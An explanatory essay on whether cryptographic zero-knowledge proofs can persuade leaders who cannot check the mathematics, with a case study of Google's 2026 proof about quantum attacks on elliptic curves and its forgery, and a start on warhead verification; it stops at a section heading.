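# Can cryptographic proofs persuade political leaders who cannot check the mathematics?

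## What a leader has to believe when a proof is accepted

A cryptographic proof is a piece of data, or an exchange of messages, that convinces a party or program, called the verifier, that a statement is true, with a small and known chance of error if certain assumptions hold. The party that makes the proof is called the prover. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that reveals nothing except that the statement is true. This property interests arms controllers because a state that is keeping an agreement often wants to show that it is without opening its weapons or plants to a rival.

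Suppose two rival states have agreed to keep uranium enrichment below a fixed level. One sends the other a small computer file and claims that it proves compliance. Technicians in the receiving state run their verifier software, which accepts the file. An official tells the head of government, who cannot read the mathematics, that the proof checks out. She must now decide whether to lift sanctions, press for an inspection or accuse the rival of cheating. No treaty dispute in the public record has yet depended on such a report, so nobody knows from experience how a leader would take it. But we can work out fairly exactly what she would have to believe for the report to settle anything.

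### Proving a thing without showing it

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, started from the difference between writing a proof in a book and explaining it in class. The writer has to answer every possible question in advance, while the lecturer only has to answer the questions that listeners ask. A listener who picks questions unpredictably will soon catch a lecturer who is bluffing. An interactive proof works like the lecture, and it never gives complete certainty. Blum (1986), in *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It*, described the evidence as "highly convincing (but not absolutely certain)".

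As a first example, suppose Alice, the prover, claims to know the two prime factors of a large number N, and Bob, the verifier, wants to be sure of it without being told them. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but no known method lets an ordinary computer recover them from N in a practical amount of time once N has several hundred digits. *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a review by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes a method for convincing Bob. It relies on the fact that finding square roots "modulo N", working only with the remainders left after division by N, is easy for someone who knows the factors but not for someone who doesn't. One round goes as follows.

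1. Bob picks a secret number x, squares it and sends Alice the remainder, y.
2. Alice picks a fresh random number r and sends back two numbers, r² and y × r², again as remainders.
3. Bob picks one of the two at random and asks for its square root.
4. Alice replies with r, or with r times a square root of y.
5. Bob squares her answer and checks that everything fits.

In this example N is 77, which is far too small for real use. Bob picks 10, squares it to get 100, and sends Alice 23, the remainder after dividing by 77. Alice picks 13 and sends 15 and 37. If Bob asks about the 15, she answers 13. If he asks about the 37, she answers 46, and Bob can confirm that 46 squared leaves a remainder of 37.

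If Alice doesn't know the factors, she can prepare for either question but not both. She can pick r honestly and be ready for the first number, or choose a square as the second number and work backwards to the first. If she could answer both, dividing one answer by the other would give her a square root of y, which she cannot find. She therefore passes each round with probability 1/2. Her chance of passing 20 rounds with fresh numbers is about one in a million, and of passing 40, about one in a trillion. Cryptographers call this property soundness, meaning that a verifier accepts a false statement only with negligible probability. Bob gets only one answer per round, and the random r masks anything he could have used to work out the factors.

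Diplomats have no interest in factoring, but the technique is general. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, the later journal version of Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff's work (1989), reports a theorem by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson that, under a common assumption about hard problems, every statement with short evidence that a computer can check quickly has a zero-knowledge proof. That covers statements such as "this program, run on the data we fixed last month, returns the answer 'within the limit'". A state can fix its data by publishing a commitment, a short value that keeps the data hidden but prevents the state from changing them afterwards.

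### Why Bob cannot pass on what he knows

After forty rounds Bob has every reason to believe Alice, but the transcript won't convince anyone else, because he could have written it without her. He would first decide which question to "ask" and then choose numbers to suit. With N = 77, he can pick 46, square it to get 37, and divide by 23 to get the 15 that Alice supposedly sent, and the invented round looks just like the real one.

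No better design will remove this problem while keeping the exchange as it is, because the verifier's ability to make up the conversation also protects Alice's secret. Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate this protection with a newspaper reporter who wonders whether to telephone a police officer about a crime. If the reporter could type out the same conversation at home, he would learn nothing from the call. Zero knowledge means that the verifier could have made up the conversation in the same way, so the conversation is no evidence for anyone else.

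In their account, Bob need trust only the randomness of his own coin tosses. But a leader who was not in the room has to believe that Bob chose his questions unpredictably, that he did not pass them to Alice beforehand, and that the exchange took place at all. The leader can send one or more people to toss the coins for her, but then she has to believe them. *How To Prove Yourself*, a paper Fiat and Shamir gave at a cryptography conference in 1986, makes the same point about a judge who sees only the transcript. This is a drawback for treaties because, as Marleau and colleagues remark, third parties may want to know that the two sides are not colluding.

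Fiat and Shamir also found a way to choose the questions without Bob's coins, and nearly every proof that a government might receive as a file relies on it. The method uses a hash function, a fixed public procedure that turns any data into a short string of bits that looks random and that nobody can predict without running the procedure. The prover writes down her opening numbers for all the rounds at once, feeds them to the hash function and uses the resulting bits as the questions. She cannot choose opening numbers to suit the questions, because changing the numbers changes the questions. She then adds her answers. The challenge number y must also come from a public source. The result is a non-interactive proof, a fixed file that anyone can check without taking Bob's word about his coins.

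One drawback is that the prover now works in private and can retry. A traveller with a forged passport will not risk the airport on a one-in-a-million chance, but at her own desk she can try a million sets of opening numbers, throw away the failures and send the success. Fiat and Shamir therefore raised the exponent from 20 to at least 72, which increases the expected number of attempts from about a million to nearly five thousand billion billion. Designers now aim higher. *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2* (Kadianakis, 2025), written for the Ethereum Foundation, which supports a large cryptocurrency network, gives 128 as the target for proofs meant to guard hundreds of billions of dollars.

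The security argument also requires a new assumption. It treats the hash function as a truly random function, which no real hash function is. For decades, the known failures involved protocols designed to fail. Then, in *How to Prove False Statements* (2025), Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov broke a standard protocol with some use in practice. Whatever hash function the protocol's designers choose, an attacker can rewrite a program so that it computes exactly what it did before, yet the protocol will accept a proof of a false result. Specialists differ over how much this matters. Cryptography Engineering's *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025) says the idealised models behind such arguments give confidence in schemes that may be wholly insecure in the real world. Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* calls the result exciting as theory but unlikely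 to lead to practical attacks, because the cases remain contrived.

For a treaty, it matters who writes the program, because the attack requires one that the attacker helped write. A state that drafts the test of its own compliance would meet that condition. Joint drafting would help, and in time a different kind of proof might also help. Scientific American's *How ‘effectively zero-knowledge’ proofs could transform cryptography* explains that Rahul Ilango of the Institute for Advanced Study has constructed proofs that need no interaction and can't be used to pass off a false statement, though they rely on a slightly weaker definition of secrecy.

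### Five beliefs behind one word

When the verifier software accepts the file, then, the leader can take it as showing compliance only if she also believes that

- the proved statement, meaning the exact formal claim that the proof establishes, matches what the treaty requires in words;
- the data that went into the proof describe the real plant;
- the mathematics is right and the protocol is sound;
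- the verifier software, and the machine that runs it, do what their makers claim;
- the adviser who reports the result is competent and truthful.

Each of these is a trust assumption, something the leader has not checked but that must be true for an accepted proof to mean what it seems to mean.

Whether the proven claim matches the treaty is partly a legal question. A treaty may forbid enrichment above 5 per cent anywhere in a country, while the proof establishes only that forty listed sensors gave readings below 5 per cent from January to June. The proof does not cover a hidden plant without a sensor. A competent diplomat will spot that gap once somebody has put the formal claim into plain words. Programming can introduce smaller gaps. To prove anything about a computation, programmers must translate it into a "circuit", in effect a long list of equations, and the verifier checks only those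 equations. If a programmer leaves one out, honest software still fills in the right number and every test passes, but a cheat can fill in a different number. *SoK* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024) collects 141 publicly reported flaws in SNARKs, a widely used family of short non-interactive proofs. Of these, 99 were in the circuits, including 34 caused by translating the intended logic wrongly.

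A leader who accepts a proof has to believe the data behind it. Los Alamos National Laboratory has described a very similar case, in which sensors at an enrichment plant sign their readings cryptographically, an algorithm compares the readings with the operator's declared enrichment level, and a short proof goes to international regulators, who see none of the readings. The laboratory, which researches such proofs and has reason to be enthusiastic about them, calls them "trustless yet trustworthy". But a signature shows only that a particular key signed a particular number. Someone who has been to the plant has to judge whether the sensor was on the right pipe and whether anyone fed it less enriched gas.

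The mathematics is the most certain item on the list, but some widely deployed proofs rested on unproven conjectures, and researchers disproved several of these in 2025. The title of Fenzi and Sanso (2025) states their finding: *Small-field hash-based SNARGs are less sound than conjectured*. Kadianakis warns that an advertised 100 bits of security might be only 80. Forgery would then take about a million times less computation than promised, though still a great deal, and an adviser who had quoted the old figure to a head of government would have to correct it. Some systems also begin with a "trusted setup", in which the organisers generate a random secret and must then destroy it, because anyone who keeps a copy can forge proofs. Two rival states would have to negotiate who runs the setup.

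The software is much weaker. Chaliasos and colleagues, who insist that these systems are not "just math", collected 141 flaws, of which 124 broke soundness, meaning they could have let a cheat get a false statement accepted. The count doesn't measure how often a given verifier fails, because most of the flaws were found in security audits, often with no demonstration that anyone could exploit them. The researchers knew of no malicious attack at the time, but one followed in February 2026. zkSecurity, a firm that sells such audits, reports in *On ZK Security, ZK Summit, and a Decade of Progress* (2026) that an attacker drained about $5,000 from a service called Veil, whose operators had skipped one step of the setup, so that anyone who noticed could forge proofs. Google's zero-knowledge proof of a quantum attack has also been forged, so the problem is not confined to obscure pools of money.

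Publishing the verifier's source code helps people find mistakes, but it is less help against malice. *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson's 1984 Turing Award lecture, explains why. Before a computer can run source code, a program called a compiler must translate it into machine instructions. Thompson altered a compiler so that it inserted a secret password of his own whenever it translated the program that checks passwords at login. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have seen this, so he added a second alteration that made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it translated a new copy of itself. He could then delete both from the source code. A reader would find nothing wrong in the source code of the compiler or the login program, but the secret password would still work. Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself",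 and he thought the same trick would be even harder to detect in hardware.

David A. Wheeler showed in his doctoral dissertation that one can check a suspect compiler for tampering by rebuilding it with a second, unrelated compiler and comparing the results bit by bit. A rival who wanted to hide something would then have had to corrupt both compilers. The check helps, but specialists have to carry it out, and the leader will hear about it from them.

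The leader also has to trust the adviser who reports the result. An official who favours the treaty may report an acceptance and omit the caveats, and one who opposes it may overstate what a rejection means. The leader ought to know that a rejected or missing proof, unlike an accepted one, establishes nothing about cheating. In an interactive proof, as Goldwasser and colleagues note, the prover never has to convince anybody that a statement is false, and 14 of the flaws in the *SoK* collection could make an honest prover fail.

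### What a very small number is worth

Some invented figures show how these beliefs combine. Let the soundness error be 2⁻¹²⁸, about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, and let there be a 1 per cent chance that the verifier software has a serious flaw that a cheat could find and use. The chance that a false statement gets through is then

0.01 + 0.99 × 2⁻¹²⁸ ≈ 0.01.

The total doubt is 1 per cent, to more than thirty decimal places. A good audit that halved the chance of a flaw would halve the doubt, while doubling the exponent from 128 to 256 would make no noticeable difference.

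An accepted proof is still useful evidence. Suppose the leader had thought there was a one in five chance that the rival was cheating. Of 1,000 such rivals, the 800 honest ones would pass, along with 2 of the 200 cheats because of the flaw. An accepted proof therefore reduces her suspicion from 20 per cent to 2 in 802, or about a quarter of one per cent, a larger reduction than most intelligence reports achieve. If there is also a 5 per cent chance that the proved statement doesn't cover the way this rival cheats, about 12 of the 200 cheats would pass, and her remaining suspicion would be about 1.5 per cent, six times as high. An adviser would therefore help her most by spending the briefing on that 5 per cent and admitting that it is a guess.

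### Judging people one cannot check

John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that relying on experts can be more rational than thinking for oneself, and that experts themselves do it constantly. He pointed to a particle physics paper with ninety-nine authors, none of whom could have vouched for all of it. On his view, a leader is not at fault for being unable to follow the proof. She can have good reasons to believe that other people have good reasons to accept it, but she needs some way to tell who those people are.

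Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use when experts disagree: the experts' arguments and how well they answer each other, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge experts (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and the experts' past record.

Goldman warned that the agreement of further experts adds little or nothing if they merely repeat what one authority told them. Ten laboratories that download the same verifier software and run it on the same file provide little more assurance than one. Almost everyone in this field also has an interest that could bias them: auditors sell audits, national laboratories want research funding, and the leader's own agencies may have views on the treaty.

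The past record is the most promising of the five, because an outsider can sometimes read it. Goldman's example was astronomy, where a layman cannot follow the calculation of an eclipse but can see whether the eclipse arrives. Similarly, an outsider can sometimes see whether money protected by proofs has been stolen. According to zkSecurity, hundreds of millions of dollars a day now move through systems that depend on proofs, which gives thieves a strong incentive to forge one. As of May 2026, the firm had not yet seen a malicious theft of a million dollars from such a system. That is decent evidence about well-tested software, though Chaliasos and colleagues caution that in systems built for secrecy it can be hard to tell whether an attack has happened. It is not evidence about sensors in a centrifuge hall, or about a treaty clause that programmers have only recently turned into equations.

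Elizabeth Anderson was more hopeful about laypeople. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), which took climate science as its main case, she argued that an ordinary citizen with internet access can judge who has relevant expertise, who has been dishonest or has a conflict of interest, who answers criticism and submits to peer review, and whether the trustworthy experts agree. A leader can apply these tests well when there is a public record. For example, a laboratory that publishes its verifier software, rewards people who break it and openly corrects its mistakes has passed several of them. The tests are hard to apply in a crisis, when the evidence is a day old, many of the relevant facts are secret and experts have not had time to reach a consensus.

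### Trust moved, or trust spread

Zero-knowledge proofs were meant to remove the need for a trusted go-between. Goldwasser and colleagues wanted a definition under which a proof could replace "an angel" or a person the verifier trusted. Informed people disagree about whether this leaves a head of government with less to take on trust.

On one view, a leader who accepts a proof still has to trust people, but they are now cryptographers, programmers and whoever installed the sensors instead of inspectors. She may well be worse off, since she has a lifetime's practice in judging officials and diplomats but none in judging hash functions. Thompson similarly suggests in the subtitle of his lecture that trusting the people who wrote the software may matter more than trusting a claim that it is free of malicious code.

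Those who take the opposing view accept that a leader must still rely on people, but argue that the number of people checking and the rivalry between them make a decisive difference. Only a handful of people see what an inspector sees, in one place on one day. A non-interactive proof can go to every ally, every hostile intelligence service and every university department with an interest in embarrassing the others, and a single competent objector can expose a fault. *Introducing zkvmBlast* (Chaliasos, Ochoa and Thakore, 2026) describes a program that already applies this principle by running one computation through many proof systems and reporting where they disagree. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, has said that the need for trust also depends on how many people understand the whole system, and falls as that number grows, according to Brave New Coin's *Ethereum shifts focus from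 speed to security with new 2026 deadline*.

The second view is stronger if the checkers fail independently. Two verifier programs that each err in 1 per cent of cases, for unrelated reasons, would both be wrong about once in ten thousand cases. But if half of those errors come from a specification that both teams followed, the chance that all the programs are wrong stays near half a per cent, however many more are built from it. Chaliasos and colleagues describe a real example, a flaw known as "Frozen Heart", which came from incomplete descriptions in the original research papers, so programmers who followed the papers could make the same mistake. Adding verifiers also can't reveal that a sensor is on the wrong pipe, because they all start from the same data. Trust in the mathematics and the software does seem to spread in the way that the optimists describe, but trust in the data and in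 the wording of the proved statement mostly shifts to people whose role is much like that of inspectors.

Having good reason to believe the proof is only part of the leader's problem. She may be persuaded without justification if a confident adviser shows her a green light on a screen and she asks nothing further. She may also have excellent grounds for accepting the proof and still feel sure that the rival is lying. Even if she is both justified and persuaded, the finding may lack political legitimacy, which requires governments and publics, including those who dislike the result, to accept that it was reached properly and that states should act on it. An opposition party that wanted sanctions kept in place will ask who checked the proof, who paid them and why anyone should take their word, rather than asking about soundness errors.

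A named inspector signs a finding and answers questions about it in public, though not always well. Opponents can attack her nationality, her employer and her methods, and she can defend them. If the government accepts a proof instead, opponents will attack the sensors, the software and the wording of the proved statement, and the government will have to find someone to answer for the proof in public.

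## Google's zero-knowledge proof of a quantum attack, and its forgery

In March 2026 Google made an important claim about a quantum attack and supported it with a zero-knowledge proof, keeping the underlying work secret. Governments and companies had to decide how to respond to a claim that almost none of their leaders could check, although no treaty was at stake. Within three weeks an outsider had forged a proof of an even better result, and about six weeks later another outsider published designs that matched Google's secret ones.

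### What Google claimed and why it held the details back

The claim concerned elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin payments, much web traffic and electronic passports. A user's private key is a very large number, k. The public key is a point on a curve, which software calculates by adding together k copies of a fixed starting point. Shortcuts make this quick, but no known method lets an ordinary computer find k from the public key in a practical amount of time. A large enough quantum computer, which nobody has yet built, could find k with an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. Its owner could then forge signatures and spend other people's money.

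Estimates of how large a quantum computer must be to break elliptic-curve cryptography affect how soon everyone has to replace it. The most important numbers in these estimates are the counts of logical qubits and Toffoli gates. A logical qubit is an error-corrected unit of quantum memory made up of hundreds of physical qubits. Toffoli gates are elementary operations that largely determine the running time. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) reports circuits, meaning complete lists of quantum operations, that would break a 256-bit key with at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or with 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. The fastest earlier design needed about 2,500 qubits and 200 million gates.

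Craig Gidney, the Google researcher who found the improvement, writes in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that he had meant to publish in full, as he had done with similar work, but met "pushback on the wisdom of publishing". The concern was that some companies, especially hardware makers, might fail to replace their cryptography in time, and a complete design might then help attackers more than defenders. The compromise was to keep the circuits secret but publish zero-knowledge proofs that they existed. Babbush and colleagues also wanted to avoid a bare assertion, because cryptocurrencies depend on public confidence and an unsupported claim that someone can break them could itself do damage.

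When Google announced the result on 31 March, Babbush and Neven (2026) wrote in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that the company had "engaged with the U.S. government". They did not name an agency or say whether officials had seen the circuits, which matters because a government whose own specialists had read them would have had little need for the proof.

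Scott Aaronson, a quantum-computing researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, had never before seen anyone announce a new mathematical result this way. In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, he writes that he first thought of the physicists who worked out in 1940 how much uranium a chain reaction needs and did not publish. The security specialists he most respected told him that the comparison was wrong and that decades of experience in their field favoured publishing.

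### What the file proved

The costly step in Shor's algorithm, which an attack repeats many times, is adding two points on the curve. Google's proof covers only this step. Its researchers wrote a public program, a simulator, that takes a secret circuit as input and

1. computes a hash of the circuit, which serves as a commitment to it;
2. derives 9,024 test inputs from the circuit's own bytes by the Fiat–Shamir method, so that the designers cannot pick easy ones;
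3. runs the circuit on each input and stops with an error if an answer is wrong;
4. counts the qubits and gates, and stops with an error if they exceed the stated limits.

An ordinary computer can do this because the circuits use only a restricted set of operations. Google ran the simulator inside a "zero-knowledge virtual machine", software that runs a program and produces a proof that it ran correctly, without revealing the secret input. The proved statement is that Google has a circuit with a particular hash that passed all 9,024 tests using at most 1,175 qubits, 2.7 million Toffoli gates and 17 million operations in total. A second proof gives limits of 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million Toffoli gates.

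These tests establish that a circuit is nearly always right, which is enough for Shor's algorithm. If a circuit gave wrong answers on more than 1 per cent of inputs, its chance of passing every test would be at most

0.99⁹⁰²⁴ ≈ 2⁻¹³⁰.

Getting from one addition to a whole attack takes some further arithmetic, which lies outside the proof but which any specialist can repeat. The attack processes the key 16 bits at a time and needs 28 additions, each with another 3 × 2¹⁶ gates for looking up values in a table. For the circuit with fewer qubits, this gives

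28 × (2,700,000 + 196,608) ≈ 81 million gates,

comfortably below the advertised 90 million. The table also needs 16 more qubits, for a total of 1,191.

The figures that alarmed people were estimates that the proof did not cover. Babbush and colleagues estimated that a machine with fewer than half a million physical qubits could find a private key about nine minutes after the public key appears. They assumed that the machine's control system reacts in 10 microseconds, allowed 50 per cent extra time for each of 70 million gates, and got about 18 minutes. They then halved this, because an attacker can do half of the work before the victim's public key appears. Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief might be able to redirect one in transit. The reasoning is sensible, but no cryptographic proof could establish it, because the machine doesn't exist. An adviser who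 told a minister that Google had proved Bitcoin breakable in nine minutes would have been wrong.

Within days, the cryptography firm Symbolic Software set out these gaps in *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress*, which adds that the proof does not cover how errors build up over 28 successive imperfect additions. A crude calculation suggests that an attack would still usually work, because if each addition succeeds 99% of the time, all 28 succeed about 75% of the time. The firm called Google's paper "a strong signal that is not yet conclusive evidence".

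The proof system that Google used itself depends on elliptic curves. As Babbush and colleagues acknowledge, someone with a sufficiently large quantum computer could forge the proof. An archived proof of this kind would then convince only people who were sure that it dated from before such machines, which would matter for any agreement meant to last decades.

### A better result with no gates

*We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, which the security firm Trail of Bits published on 17 April, presents a proof of a circuit with 1,164 qubits, 8.3 million operations and zero Toffoli gates. These claimed figures beat both of Google's circuits on every measure. Google's original software accepted the proof under the same verification key as the genuine ones. This key is a short value that identifies which program the prover ran, so a match was supposed to assure readers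 that the circuit had gone through Google's own tests.

Keegan Ryan forged the proof by looking for a circuit file that would make the simulator miscount, which is an ordinary software security problem. He had not found a better quantum attack.

The simulator lacked two checks. Google's programmers had skipped a test of whether each instruction in the file was one of the 18 permitted kinds, presumably to save computing time. Ryan could use an instruction code outside the permitted range to make the simulator carry out a Toffoli gate without counting it. The simulator also did not check that an operation's inputs and output were different qubits. Ryan could name the same qubit for all of them and so reset it to zero in one step, although such operations on a quantum computer must be reversible and so cannot erase information. His circuit used nearly six million Toffoli gates before he hid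 them, more than twice as many as Google's, and no quantum computer could have run it.

The forgery still took skill. Ryan's first working version needed 1,288 qubits and beat only one of Google's two proofs. To get below 1,175, he had to adapt a memory-saving technique from a 2003 paper. But an intelligence service that wanted to forge a proof could find people with that skill.

Ryan produced his forgery without breaking any cryptography. His file correctly established that Google's program had run to the end on some hidden input and reported those figures, much as a notary might honestly certify the reading on a faulty scale. The fault was that the proof covered only what the program reported, while readers took it to mean that somebody had an efficient quantum circuit.

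Any specialist would have been suspicious of the zero, because every known way of adding points on this curve needed millions of Toffoli gates. But Ryan chose that number, and he explains that the same trick let him claim any number he liked. If he had entered 1.9 million, which a genuine circuit reached about six weeks later, the claim would have looked like a believable advance, and nobody could have told from the proof that it was false.

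The bug was much more serious because Google kept its circuits secret. If Google had published them, a reader who doubted the simulator's gate count could have checked it with different software. Instead, everyone had to rely on that one program to examine the circuits.

### The repair and the reproduction

Google corrected the program and issued new proofs. The entry for the paper by Babbush and colleagues in a public cryptology archive now carries the note "v2 patches software bug enabling exploit against ZKP soundness". Babbush and colleagues keep their estimates in the revised paper and state that the circuits are unchanged. Trail of Bits agrees that the bug did not affect Google's scientific claims. But strictly speaking, the March files had lost their value as evidence, because someone without a good circuit could have produced them. The new files do provide evidence, as long as the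 corrected program has no similar flaw.

The repair changed the program, and therefore its public verification key. The published hashes of the circuits changed too, because Google now hashed the original circuit files instead of a processed form of them. This explanation is reasonable, and the old hashes still match the old proofs. But an outsider who doesn't have the circuits cannot confirm that an old hash and a new one belong to the same circuit, and has to take Google's word for it. Few people minded in this case, but in a dispute between rival states, one could easily accuse the other of cheating if its commitment changed after someone exposed a flaw.

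An open reproduction gave people much firmer grounds for belief. On 1 June Gidney announced that a researcher at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, had matched his work. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) describes circuits with about 1.5 per cent more qubits than Google's and somewhat fewer Toffoli gates. Schrottenloher tested them on 10,000 random inputs. To save time, his simulation replaces some exact arithmetic blocks with ordinary functions instead of running every gate, but he released the code, so anyone can test it more thoroughly.

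Gidney had not expected the proofs to last the year. Four months before the announcement, his team had published a paper on a different quantum algorithm that explained the same way of saving memory in multiplication. He now thinks the experiment was a mistake and that "we should just publish openly." Announcing a secret solution draws attention to the problem, and knowing that a solution exists can make it much easier to find. Criminals and hostile governments also learn from a proof whom to threaten for the details.

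*ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports on an open contest that soon followed, in which more than a hundred people, working with AI agents, publicly improved point-addition circuits. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation co-wrote both this paper and Google's. The version the contest's organisers adapted for a full attack uses fewer qubits and gates than either of Google's circuits, though they caution that differences in design and counting rule out a strict ranking.

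| Circuit for one point addition | Qubits | Toffoli gates | Can outsiders inspect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | No |
| Babbush and colleagues, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | No |
| Trail of Bits, forged | 1,164 | 0 claimed, about 6 million used | Yes, after the firm released its code |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million | Yes |
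| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million | Yes |
| Long and colleagues, adapted for a full attack | 1,162 | 1.7 million | Yes |

### Whom people believed

Well before the forgery, specialists were arguing about whether the proof could replace independent review. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets many of the cryptographic standards used worldwide, hosts a public mailing list on the subject. On 2 April, Simon (2026) asked there, in *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google*, whether anybody had reviewed the attack. He wrote that he was usually doubtful when researchers withheld details, but that the paper had "some very well reputed names on it" and that Google had adopted a faster timetable for replacing its own cryptography than any government he knew of.

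Marin Ivezic, a consultant, replied that the proof made the circuit claims verifiable and was arguably stronger than traditional peer review for this type of claim. He then immediately listed the authors and mentioned Gidney's earlier work. Marcel Tiepelt found the numbers unsurprising because they resembled an openly published estimate for RSA, another widely used cryptosystem. Jeffrey Burdges said that this was not his field and that he had not checked, but he suspected that the tests varied only one of the two points in each addition and so revealed little about how the circuit handled the other. He called the proof "a cute way to generate buzz".

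None of the four mentioned running the verifier software, and doing so would not have helped, because it would have accepted a forgery too. They relied on the kinds of evidence that philosophers such as Goldman recommend to novices: the authors' record, the agreement of other work and signs of vested interests. After the reproduction, Ivezic (2026) wrote in *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* that the estimate had moved from "claimed but unverifiable" to "confirmed and reproducible". The first phrase is hard to reconcile with what he had told the mailing list in April.

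An exchange under Aaronson's post is a small example of how a proof persuades someone. A reader, Danylo Yakymenko, objected that Google had proved something about a circuit known only by its hash, and asked how anyone could tell that the hash belonged to the circuit in the paper. Gidney answered that the proof ties the hash to the circuit that passed the tests, and pointed him to the documentation. Another reader explained it at greater length. Yakymenko worked through the idea, withdrew his objection and apologised. The proof was already public, but he needed people to explain it. Several other commenters dismissed the announcement as marketing and complained that quantum hardware had not improved, a complaint that no proof about a circuit could have answered.

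Companies acted quickly, though not because of the proof alone. Google had set a 2029 target for its own migration shortly before it published the paper. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of the world's web traffic, brought its timetable forward the following week. In explaining the change, Cloudflare mentioned that Google had supplied a zero-knowledge proof instead of the algorithm, but gave more prominence to an estimate that Oratomic, a quantum-computing company, had released on the same day. Oratomic had explained its basic approach but had also deliberately left out crucial details. Cloudflare evidently did not rank the two results by which had the better cryptographic proof.

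Symbolic Software, despite its reservations, told clients to design all new systems with quantum-resistant cryptography. It reasoned that moving too early wastes some engineering effort, while moving too late may permanently expose secrets. That decision doesn't require much confidence in the proof. A head of government deciding whether to accuse a rival of cheating, or to lift sanctions, has no similarly low-risk precaution and would need to be much surer.

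The US government's main public action was the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 22 June. It opens with the danger of adversaries having large quantum computers and the risk that they are already collecting encrypted American data to read later. The opening does not mention Google's result or any other study. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the order leads to deadlines for the government's most valuable systems, with the end of 2030 for the cryptography that sets up secret keys and the end of 2031 for digital signatures. The White House gave "the reality of the accelerating quantum industry" as its reason for hurrying.

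Some reporters saw a closer connection. *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* places the order after research that had lowered the estimated resources needed for an attack, and after the new timetables at Google and Cloudflare. Representatives of Google and IBM attended the signing, according to Crypto Valley Journal. But the Center for Cybersecurity Policy notes that the administration's cyber strategy of March 2026 had already committed it to quantum-resistant cryptography. By the time the president signed the order, Ryan had forged the proof, Google had repaired it and Schrottenloher had published circuits that anyone could inspect, so officials who wanted evidence no longer needed the proof. No standards body is known to have endorsed or rejected it. NIST had its own draft plan to phase out vulnerable cryptography by 2035, and the mailing-list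 thread records subscribers' views, not the institute's.

### Moved trust and open code

Trail of Bits concludes that zero-knowledge systems shift trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers, proof systems and cryptographers. The Google case supports this conclusion. Google's paper had nine authors, including the Stanford cryptographer Dan Boneh, but was still published with a simulator that would approve an impossible circuit. An outsider who ran the verifier in early April and saw it accept the file was relying on a few lines of code that the programmers had not written carefully enough.

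Yet Ryan says "the sole reason" he could find and demonstrate the flaws was that Google had published a well-documented simulator and thorough instructions for making proofs. It took him less than three weeks, and everyone could see both the mistake and the correction. If Google had asked a private panel to inspect the circuits and sign a statement, outsiders would have had no comparable way to catch an error by the panel.

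I would be too generous, however, to count on the same result in a treaty dispute.

Ryan worked for a firm that gains customers by publicising flaws, and he dealt with Google before he announced this one. An intelligence service that found the same bug would have good reason to keep quiet and use it later to forge a proof with believable numbers. A leader could then conclude very little from three weeks without a reported flaw, unless she knew that capable people had looked and would have spoken up.

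An independent reproduction like Schrottenloher's would be even harder for a proof about a rival's enrichment records, which nobody can rebuild from published papers. He could rebuild Google's result because the mathematics of a curve is the same everywhere, and once he had published his circuits, it hardly mattered whether anyone trusted Google's file. If someone forged a proof about enrichment records, the state that made the original could correct the software and issue a new file, but other governments would have only its word that both files were based on the same data, unless they could send someone to check the records.

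## Zero-knowledge checks on nuclear warheads

A nuclear-armed state that promises to dismantle a thousand warheads cannot settle doubts by disclosing their design, whereas Google could have ended the argument about its circuits by publishing them. The state's rival will want to know that the objects entering the dismantling hall are real warheads, but obvious checks, such as opening the casing or taking an X-ray, would show the rival how the weapon works. American officials faced this problem in the 1960s, when the Atomic Energy Commission tested ways of demonstrating that it had destroyed a weapon. The Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* quotes a 1969 report on the subject, which warned that classified design information would be revealed "even at the lowest level of intrusion".

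Negotiators have mostly worked around the problem by counting missiles, submarines and bombers, which are large enough to watch. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, capped deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 a side. Perry (2025) explains in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* that the treaty did this by attributing a number of warheads to each delivery system. This method doesn't work for warheads in storage, or for short-range weapons, which are mobile and fit on launchers that also carry conventional arms. The US government thinks Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000 short-range warheads.

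Since the 1990s, laboratories have tried to build an information barrier, a machine that measures a warhead's radiation inside a sealed box and shows the inspector only a green or red light. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, point out that the host, the state that owns the warhead, must be sure that the box lets no secrets out, while the inspector must be sure that the green light reflects a genuine measurement. They proposed a method that never records the secret information.

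### Marbles, then neutrons

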